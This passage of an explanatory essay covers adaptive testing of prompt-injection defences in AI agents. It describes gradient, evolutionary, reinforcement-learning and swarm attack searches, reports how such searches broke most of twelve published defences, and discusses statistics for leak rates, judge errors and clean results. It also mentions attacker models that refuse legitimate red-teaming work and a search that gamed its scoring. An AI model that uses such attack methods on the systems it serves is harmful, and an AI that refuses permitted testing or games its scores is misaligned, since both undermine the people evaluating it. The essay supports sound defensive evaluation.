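*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a similar problem in a test of Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's use of tools. In one of three groups of tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent. In the one such task examined, the model had read the planted instruction and ignored it. This group couldn't show whether Progent worked, and it lowered the average attack success rates. Across all three groups, Progent cut the rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Without the uninformative group, the rates would have been about 39% and 6%. A tester of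 delegates should report such scenarios separately and try a stronger attack on them.

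## How is an adaptive attack search run, and when can it stop?

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate messages, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and adjusts how it writes the next batch. For example, a seller's agent practising on a copy of the machine buyer might try eight opening messages, notice that two questions about payment terms drew the most revealing replies, and write the next eight as variations on those two.

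Each pass through the loop can find new attacks, but nobody knows how many remain, so the tester also needs rules for when to stop.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient methods such as GCG need access to the model's parameters. GCG, which typically uses 256,000 queries per run, calculates which replacement tokens should push the model towards a chosen reply, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared it with TAP, which works on text alone. In TAP, one language model writes variations on an injection, another rates the target's compliance from 1 to 10, and the program drops variations that have drifted off topic. On 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues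 attribute the gap to GCG's instability when computing power is limited.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the method section of the paper that described it. The model then worked in sessions of five rounds, seeing the system's output and a score after every attempt. After 32 separate sessions on a case, a training algorithm adjusted the model's weights to favour the attempts that had scored well. Against Data Sentinel, the defence with a secret key, the early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training, the model found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. A tester who had stopped during the early failures would have reported a strong defence.

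Evolutionary search improves a pool of candidate attacks without changing the attacking model's weights. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a selection of past attempts with their scores and wrote eight new ones. A critic model rated each result from 1 to 10, and the attacking model also saw the target's output. The program maintained several separate populations and kept the best candidate for each range of length and novelty, so that one early success didn't crowd out other ideas. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact evolutionary algorithm matters much.

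Human testers follow the same steps by hand. They write an attack, watch what the agent does, and revise the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues used these methods on twelve published defences, choosing for each the attacks they thought most likely to work.

Three defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt automatically optimised to resist jailbreaks. Evolutionary search succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching about 95% of the time or more. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time.

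Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning broke two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. Against the third, MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time (5% in the paper's detailed results), while evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise, and that in work on images only training against freshly optimised attacks gave real robustness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise finds such training brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

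The remaining families are filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) and defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance (Data Sentinel and MELON). The table shows how most of the defences tested on AgentDojo performed with two different underlying models. The fixed attack is a single standard template.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
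|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test on that model couldn't have shown whether a defence worked. The adaptive search still succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios.

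GPT-5 Mini was still harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, and some defences seem to have helped it. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting, while the rate against Gemini barely changed. I would be cautious about that drop because the search ran once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would make the success rate against GPT-5 Mini much higher.

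PIGuard was the most resistant filter with Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. A less strict version would be more useful, but nobody knows how resistant it would be.

The median query counts also leave out every scenario that the search failed to break. GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard has a median of 82 queries, but only across the 49% of scenarios where the search succeeded. Counting each failure as "more than 800" queries would raise the median above 800.

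Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions were bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on tasks where the plan depends on outside data, such as haggling.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, participants wrote text for an agent to come across during its work, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They beat all 40. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the text, and the shortest successful text on each challenge earned $200, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

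In 29 scenarios, the participants and the evolutionary search faced the same task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all 29 and generally needed fewer queries.

Nasr and colleagues warn that this comparison is uneven. Up to several hundred people tried a scenario independently, while the program had one run without restarts. People's skill varied widely, they spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios, and one human attempt takes far longer than one automated query. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people.

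The participants were also at a disadvantage, because the organisers gave the models false names and didn't say whether a defence was present, whereas the search program received the filters' confidence scores. The comparison is good evidence that one automated run misses attacks that exist, but much weaker evidence that a skilled person is better than a program. A firm that hires one expert to test its machine buyer shouldn't expect the results of 500 people.

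Average success per submission would have been even more misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may not have made the model more vulnerable, because the figures also depend on who submitted, how often, and what they had already learned.

### Stronger automated attackers in 2026

Work in 2026 has confirmed the main finding about adaptive attacks, but programs have begun to overtake people at finding them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a valid break, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. On scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants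 had.

Wallace and colleagues also measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They gave the same attacking model a fixed number of queries and let it either make independent attempts or read each result before writing the next attempt. The model succeeded more often when it read the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. A tester with 300 practice sessions should therefore not use them all for messages written in advance.

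*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) replaced the single attacking model with eight teams of two agents. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target call an unrelated and usually harmless tool, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the request was about tutoring. They tried injections, posted notes for their teammates and consulted a ranking of the best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 candidates per scenario, for a total of 320.

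The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. Three smaller Gemini models each failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. A tester who had only the smaller models would have reported no successful attacks. Hofer and colleagues found a similar effect with TAP, and noticed that some attacking models refuse to write attacks because of their safety training. Such refusals lower the measured leak rate without making the delegate safer.

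An attacker can also use what it learns in one scenario in the next. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without a list of known strategies, and the target held out in 35% of scenarios. When the program added each successful strategy to a shared list, the target held out in only 5%. A large dealer that meets the same AI buyer every week would have the same advantage, so a test that wipes the attacker's memory after every scenario could miss many attacks that would work.

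These experiments measure how often Gemini models follow planted instructions when the defences outside the models are switched off, so their percentages don't predict how often a delegate would leak a price ceiling. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this test reused old attacks on new models, so it is closer to a static test than to a new round of attacks by people.

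### Defences that survived

Some defences have withstood adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups holding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary software filter that checked each reply before it reached the user let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for secrets such as passwords, which the software can search for, but less so for the machine buyer's ceiling, which can get out through a question about a deposit or the pattern of the buyer's offers.

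Progent, the defence that restricts an agent's use of tools, also withstood an adaptive attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the attacker disguised a harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step so that the model that writes Progent's rules would allow it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

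An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard attack is a warning sign. In this case, the polite disguise probably also made the agent less inclined to obey. The attack was a single handwritten template tried on one small model, and according to the paper, the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent might well withstand a proper search, since an attacker has to get past a software rule as well as persuade a model, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

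Many new defences still come with little adaptive testing. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM, 2026) trained models to separate instructions from data. Planted instructions then succeeded 0.02% to 5.6% of the time on two fixed benchmarks, but an attacking model that could talk to the trained models for up to 20 turns succeeded 63% to 72% of the time. Adaptiveness is not the only difference between the two tests, because the conversational attacker also spoke as the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. But a seller's agent also gets many turns, so a firm choosing a delegate would want to see both results.

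### When the score misleads the search

An attack search may find nothing because it gets too little feedback to improve. *PISmith* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement-learning method stalls near zero reward against strong defences because too few attempts succeed for it to learn from. PISmith changes the training so that the attacker keeps exploring and learns more from its rare successes.

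An attack search can fail even when it uses published code. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting prompt injection, ran PISmith's published code against various models and defences, and in most combinations the reward never rose above zero. The paper left these runs out of its robustness results instead of counting them as a success for its defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

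Partial credit helps the search along, so Nasr and colleagues used a critic with a ten-point scale. But the search can then find ways to score well without achieving the goal, as happened in their work on StruQ. The test was whether an attacker could make the target model print a particular term instead of doing its task, and the attacking model could choose both the term and the text around it. It repeated a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. The score rose only because language models tend to continue repetition, which has little to do with whether StruQ works. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded in this way.

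A search against the machine buyer could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the program gives full marks to any reply containing "55,000", and the attacking agent knows the practice copy's ceiling. It can ask, "Is 55,000 too much?" and the delegate may answer, "I can't comment on 55,000." The attack gets full marks, although a real seller would have learned nothing from the reply.

The tester can catch this by running the same attack on a copy with a ceiling of 48,000. If the reply still mentions 55,000, the number came from the question. A better design hides the ceiling from the attacking agent and scores the agent's final guess. GPT-Red's training had a similar safeguard: ordinary software and language models checked every attack and gave no reward to those that broke the rules.

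### When to stop

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps. The curve should eventually flatten, and if it is still rising, the search isn't finished. They then suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success increases. The search by Kurakin and colleagues would have failed this check at 150 queries, because increasing the number to 320 raised the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 34. Those two results aren't enough to tell whether the search had finished at 320.

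A search can get stuck on one idea, so a flat curve isn't enough reason to stop. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but they expected new runs to break more scenarios. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting image attacks from random points and report that using at least ten works well. When testing a delegate, a new starting point could be a different opening message, a different attacking model or a different person.

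Hofer and colleagues show how much repetition can matter. TAP had a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, but it succeeded on 30% of task pairs when given four independent attempts. (Four attempts at 5% each could account for at most 20%, so the two figures probably count success differently.)

Suppose a tester of the machine buyer splits the 10,000 practice sessions allowed in each scenario between two separate runs, with these invented results:

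| Practice sessions in each run | Scenarios with a leak, first run | Second run | Either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,250 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 2,500 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 11 | 17 |

Both runs pass the doubling test, since neither broke any new scenarios between 2,500 and 5,000 sessions. But one run broke 12 scenarios and the other 11, with only six in common, so a third run would probably find more. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population. The same method gives about $12 \times 11 / 6 = 22$ vulnerable scenarios, assuming the runs were independent and every vulnerable scenario was equally easy to break. The true number is probably higher, because both runs tend to miss the scenarios that are hardest to break.

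How long the search should continue also depends on its purpose. The vendor claimed at most four leaks in 200 scenarios, so a tester who only wants to refute the claim can stop at the fifth leak, while one who wants to support it has to keep going until they stop finding leaks in new runs.

The search should also beat random attempts. For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred pictures. To test delegates, the attacking model can write as many messages as it does in the search, but without seeing any replies. If these messages extract as many ceilings as the search does, the feedback isn't helping and the score probably needs fixing.

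Finally, the tester should run the attack on a defence that other people have already broken, or on a delegate with a planted flaw that is hard enough to need a search. For example, a machine buyer that reveals its maximum price only after a discussion of deposits and then delivery dates tests whether the attack program can build on partial progress. If the buyer revealed its maximum to anyone who asked, almost any attack would look competent.

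None of these checks detects a search that keeps finding the same kind of attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring its search program to vary its attacks and cover six categories of failure. The program stops when it reaches its budget or when further attacks add little coverage. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 confirmed weaknesses, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. For the machine buyer, the categories could be the four ways a secret can get out.

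If the money runs out while the curve is still rising, the tester should publish the curve and describe the result as the number of leaks found so far.

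## How should leak rates be counted, and what does a clean result prove?

An attack search produces a large set of transcripts. From the same set, a tester could report that the machine buyer leaked in 1% of attempts or in 63% of scenarios. If no transcript contains a leak, the tester still has to work out how high the leak rate could be.

### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. A firm tests a delegate to learn about future negotiations, much as doctors run a trial to learn about future patients. What the rate estimates depends on the success criterion, the distribution of goals (which secrets the attackers are after, and how often) and conditions such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. Changing any of these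 can change the leak rate even if the delegate stays the same.

Testers can choose the wrong goals before any attack begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A test of the machine buyer would make the same mistake if it treated the machine's required dimensions as a secret.

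They also found comparisons between rates that estimate different things. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and others reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, while GCG succeeded on 31%. The jailbreak method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 responses to each request. GCG got one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time, so the extra attempts alone might explain the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that gives GCG 392 attempts too, using the candidate attacks it produces along the way.

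### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of extracting the secret, independently of the others. The delegate withstands one attempt with probability $1-p$ and $K$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. But the average of $p$ across scenarios isn't enough to predict this chance, as the table shows.

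| Leak probability per attempt | Average | Scenarios with a leak within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 63% |
| 2% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 1% | 43% |
| 100% in one scenario in a hundred, 0% in the rest | 1% | 1% |

All three delegates have the same expected leak rate when a firm's counterparts get one attempt, but a firm whose counterparts can try a hundred times should much prefer the last one. The tester therefore needs to report how the leak probabilities are distributed, for instance by listing the number of leaks and attempts for each scenario.

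Published results suggest that the probabilities vary. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. Many companies don't publish enough to check this. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no such test.

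A delegate can become more likely to leak at least once over many attempts even if it is no more likely to leak on the first. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 13B Chat to each of 100 harmful requests under each sampling setting. The success rate per response stayed at about 20% except in the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A vendor that makes its delegate's wording more varied could have the same effect on the machine buyer.

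The simplest way to use many attempts is to repeat the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each with a setting that made them very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, an attack that uses 50 attempts should have to succeed more often than 50 repetitions of the plain request. For the machine buyer, this baseline would be asking "What is the most you can pay?" in 50 fresh sessions.

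Running a thousand attempts in every scenario is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer. The obvious method is to measure each scenario's leak rate over 100 attempts and put it into the formula above. But a scenario with a true rate of 0.3% will usually show no leaks in 100 attempts, and the formula then treats it as if it could never leak. Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the results of all scenarios together. If $L_n$ is the share of scenarios that leak within $n$ attempts, their prediction for a larger number $N$ is

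$$L_N \approx 1-(1-L_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted value of $\alpha$ depends on how many scenarios have very low leak probabilities. If 20% of scenarios leak within 100 attempts, the predicted share that leaks within 1,000 attempts is 36% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 60% when $\alpha = 0.3$.

Feng and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions from 100 attempts missed the success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters in a request did worse than a specially trained attacking model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

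The prediction can be wrong for delegates. A beta distribution implies that every scenario will eventually leak, which is false if the firm never told the delegate the secret. The formula also treats attempts as independent, so it can underestimate the leak rate against a seller's agent that learns from each failure.

### Which attempts should count?

For a delegate, $K$ should be the number of live sessions the seller can have, not the number of practice sessions. If an attack program runs 500 practice sessions and each has a 1% chance of extracting the ceiling, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But the ceiling in the practice copy is invented, and a seller who gets one live session still has only a 1% chance of learning the real one. A seller who can open ten sessions under different names has about a 10% chance. The tester should therefore use practice sessions to choose an attack,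 then run it in fresh sessions and count only those.

When a tester tries several attacks on the same scenarios, the worst case defined earlier counts a scenario as leaky if any of the attacks works there. Suppose two attacks work reliably in the scenarios marked here:

| Scenario | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak | | Leak |
| 2 | Leak | | Leak |
| 3 | | Leak | Leak |
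| 4 | | | |
| Leak rate | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The best single attack scores 50%, but the worst case is 75%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case, partly because it makes defences easier to compare. Otherwise, one defence may do better against attack A and another against attack B, making it unclear which is stronger.

Counting a scenario as a leak whenever at least one attack succeeds can exaggerate the leak rate, because some attacks succeed by luck. If a tester tries twenty attacks in each scenario and each has a 1% chance of working, about 18% of scenarios will have at least one leak, but a seller with only one session would have a 1% chance of success whichever attack they chose. Rerunning each successful attack several times shows which ones work reliably.

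The leak rate of the best single attack is useful to know if a dealer plans to send the same messages to every buyer. But a tester who tries twenty attacks on 200 scenarios and reports the highest leak rate will probably overstate how well that attack works on new buyers, because it may have suited those scenarios by chance. To avoid this, the tester can choose the attack using one set of scenarios and measure its leak rate on another.

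### When the judge makes mistakes

All these counts assume that the judge recognises a leak. Let $a$ be the true leak rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of leaks that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of leak-free sessions that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester should expect to measure:

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

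Suppose two AI buyers each leak in 4% of sessions, and the judge catches 95% of the leaks from each. The judge also wrongly flags 1% of leak-free sessions for the first buyer, which writes short messages, and 10% for the second, which talks about budgets in general terms.

| | Terse buyer | Chatty buyer |
|---|---|---|
| True leak rate | 4% | 4% |
| Real leaks caught | 0.95 × 4% = 3.8% | 0.95 × 4% = 3.8% |
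| False alarms | 0.01 × 96% ≈ 1.0% | 0.10 × 96% = 9.6% |
| Measured leak rate | 4.8% | 13.4% |

The chatty buyer looks almost three times as leaky, although the two are equally good at keeping secrets. Using the same judge for both doesn't prevent this, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

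If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the chatty buyer, this gives $(0.134-0.10)/(0.95-0.10) = 0.04$. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a random sample of sessions, including some that the judge didn't flag. They should do this separately for each delegate and each kind of attack.

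False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sessions, a delegate that never leaks will appear to leak at least once in 100 attempts in 63% of scenarios.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly automated judges can do under attack. People reviewed 6,642 responses from jailbreak attacks on four open models that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and rated 78% of them harmless. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining judges didn't solve the problem because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

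*A Coin Flip for Safety* included only responses that one judge had already flagged, so the judges it tested would probably do better on a random sample of transcripts. The study also can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because one flagged response may well be a false alarm. Leaks of a price ceiling should be easier to judge than harmfulness, especially if the tester scores the attacker's final guess, but hints about less exact secrets still need a judge.

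### What zero leaks prove

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent sessions against the machine buyer and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%. For $n$ clean sessions,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the 3/n upper bound, where n is the number of sessions, comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. For 300 sessions with no leaks, the bound is about 1%. If the true leak rate were higher than that, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty.

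Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their series of operations. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the usual approximate formulas for a margin of error don't work when no events have been observed. The most common one would give the machine buyer a leak rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

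According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Under the rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample. This upper bound is harder to calculate when there are leaks. For four leaks in 200 scenarios, it is about 4.5%, although the measured rate is 2%. A vendor needs the bound if it promises a 2% rate for all future purchases, but not if it promises at most four leaks in a published list of 200 scenarios.

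The upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. The firm could multiply a 1% bound by a possible loss of 9,000 euros and budget 90 euros per purchase, but the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such a cautious figure in later calculations can backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. This would happen if the firm added separate bounds for its ceiling, its deadline and its staff records.

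The bound also depends on how the tester counts sessions. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Likewise, a search that uses 10,000 practice sessions in each of 200 scenarios provides at most 200 trials. If none of the 200 searches found a leak, the bound would be about 1.5%, but a vendor that counted all two million sessions would claim 0.00015%.

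Even separate sessions may not be independent. If a tester writes 30 messages and rewords each one ten times, the 300 versions tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of sessions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 sessions are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the grouping directly.

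### A bound on the attacks that were tried

A more serious limitation is that the rule of three covers only the kind of attack the tester sampled. It bounds $\hat{R}(d,f)$, the leak rate under the tester's own method of attack, not $R(d)$, the leak rate under the best permitted attack. If the 300 clean sessions all used flattery and ultimatums, the 1% bound doesn't apply to a seller's agent that asks about a ten per cent deposit.

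An AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempted attacks, for which the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that the failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor did, but the success rate rose dramatically when NIST's AI centre used new attacks developed for the upgraded model.

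A clean result in one setting may not carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Similarly, 300 clean chat sessions don't bound the leak rate of an AI buyer that also opens the seller's attachments.

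### How far should a clean result shift belief?

A firm that isn't sure whether its delegate is leaky can also ask how much a clean result should reassure it. Kaur works out the answer using Bayes' rule. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial extracts the secret if the delegate is leaky, and $q_0$ the chance if the delegate is acceptable. After $n$ independent trials without a leak,

$$\text{odds of leaky, after} = \text{odds of leaky, before} \times \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

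The table applies this to a firm that initially thinks the delegate is equally likely to be leaky or acceptable. The rates are illustrative.

| Test | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Clean trials | Chance that the delegate is leaky, down from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages, common leaks | 1% | 0.5% | 300 | 18% |
| Fixed messages, rare leaks | 0.1% | 0.05% | 300 | 46% |
| Adaptive search that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
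| Adaptive search that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |

Three hundred clean sessions are good evidence against common leaks but barely any against rare ones. A single failed adaptive search can be stronger evidence than all 300 if the search usually succeeds against leaky delegates and usually fails against acceptable ones. The last search also has a 90% success rate against leaky delegates, but it reports success almost as often against acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge raises so many false alarms. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the delegate is acceptable. So the firm can't use an attack success rate alone to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

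Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor, and such companies may benefit if customers value skilled attacks over fixed tests. But the formula follows directly from Bayes' rule, and the main calculations are correct.

Kaur concludes that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results are evidence for the same hypothesis, that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. We would expect about three failures at the lower rate and about five at the higher, so even one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. A clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and a single failure favours it by about 7 to 1. Kaur's comparison therefore doesn't show that 519 successes can outweigh one failure, and one repeatable leak still proves that the machine buyer can leak.

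The amount of evidence the firm needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If it considers trusting a leaky delegate 100 times worse than rejecting an acceptable one, and starts from even odds, it needs evidence that favors the acceptable leak rate over the unacceptable one by at least 100 to 1. With fixed messages, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials to distinguish a 0.5% leak rate from 1%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%.

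The hardest part is estimating $q_1$ for an adaptive search. Kaur recommends measuring it on a system known to have the problem. The tester can also plant a different weakness in each of ten copies of the machine buyer and count how many the search finds. If it finds nine, $q_1$ is roughly 90% for weaknesses like those. Weaknesses that nobody thought of planting may be harder to find. If the search would find only 30% of them, and $q_0$ is still 10%, a clean result lowers the chance that the delegate is leaky only from 50% to 44%.

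### What a proof would add

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of, which no number of clean sessions can do. Carlini and colleagues prefer provable methods where they are available. For an image classifier, such a method can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a given picture. But in 2019 these methods generally worked only on networks designed for them, and the best defences without proofs often appeared to withstand changes orders of magnitude larger than the proofs covered. The proofs also applied only to specific pictures, so they guaranteed nothing about new ones.

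A proof that the machine buyer keeps its secret in each of 200 scenarios would have the same gap, because the firm's next purchase would be a new scenario. A proof about where data can go is more useful. For example, a proof that sick-leave records never affect anything the delegate receives would also cover every future purchase, provided the software works as described.

The delegate needs the price ceiling, but we can still prove a limit on how much of it leaks. Suppose a simple program holds the ceiling and only answers "yes" or "no" when a seller asks whether the firm could pay a given price. Each answer reveals at most one bit on average, however clever the seller is. But a seller who knows the ceiling is a whole number of euros between 40,000 and 60,000 can halve the range with each question and find the exact figure in at most 15. This guarantee would therefore protect the ceiling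 only if the program also limited the number of answers and the seller could not get more by returning under another name.

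## What have adaptive tests of AI delegates found?

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang let an attacker practise against a delegate hundreds of times and rewrite its approach. Other tests of delegates use attacks planned in advance, or let the attacker adapt only within a single conversation, which matters when comparing their results.

### Attack and defence take turns

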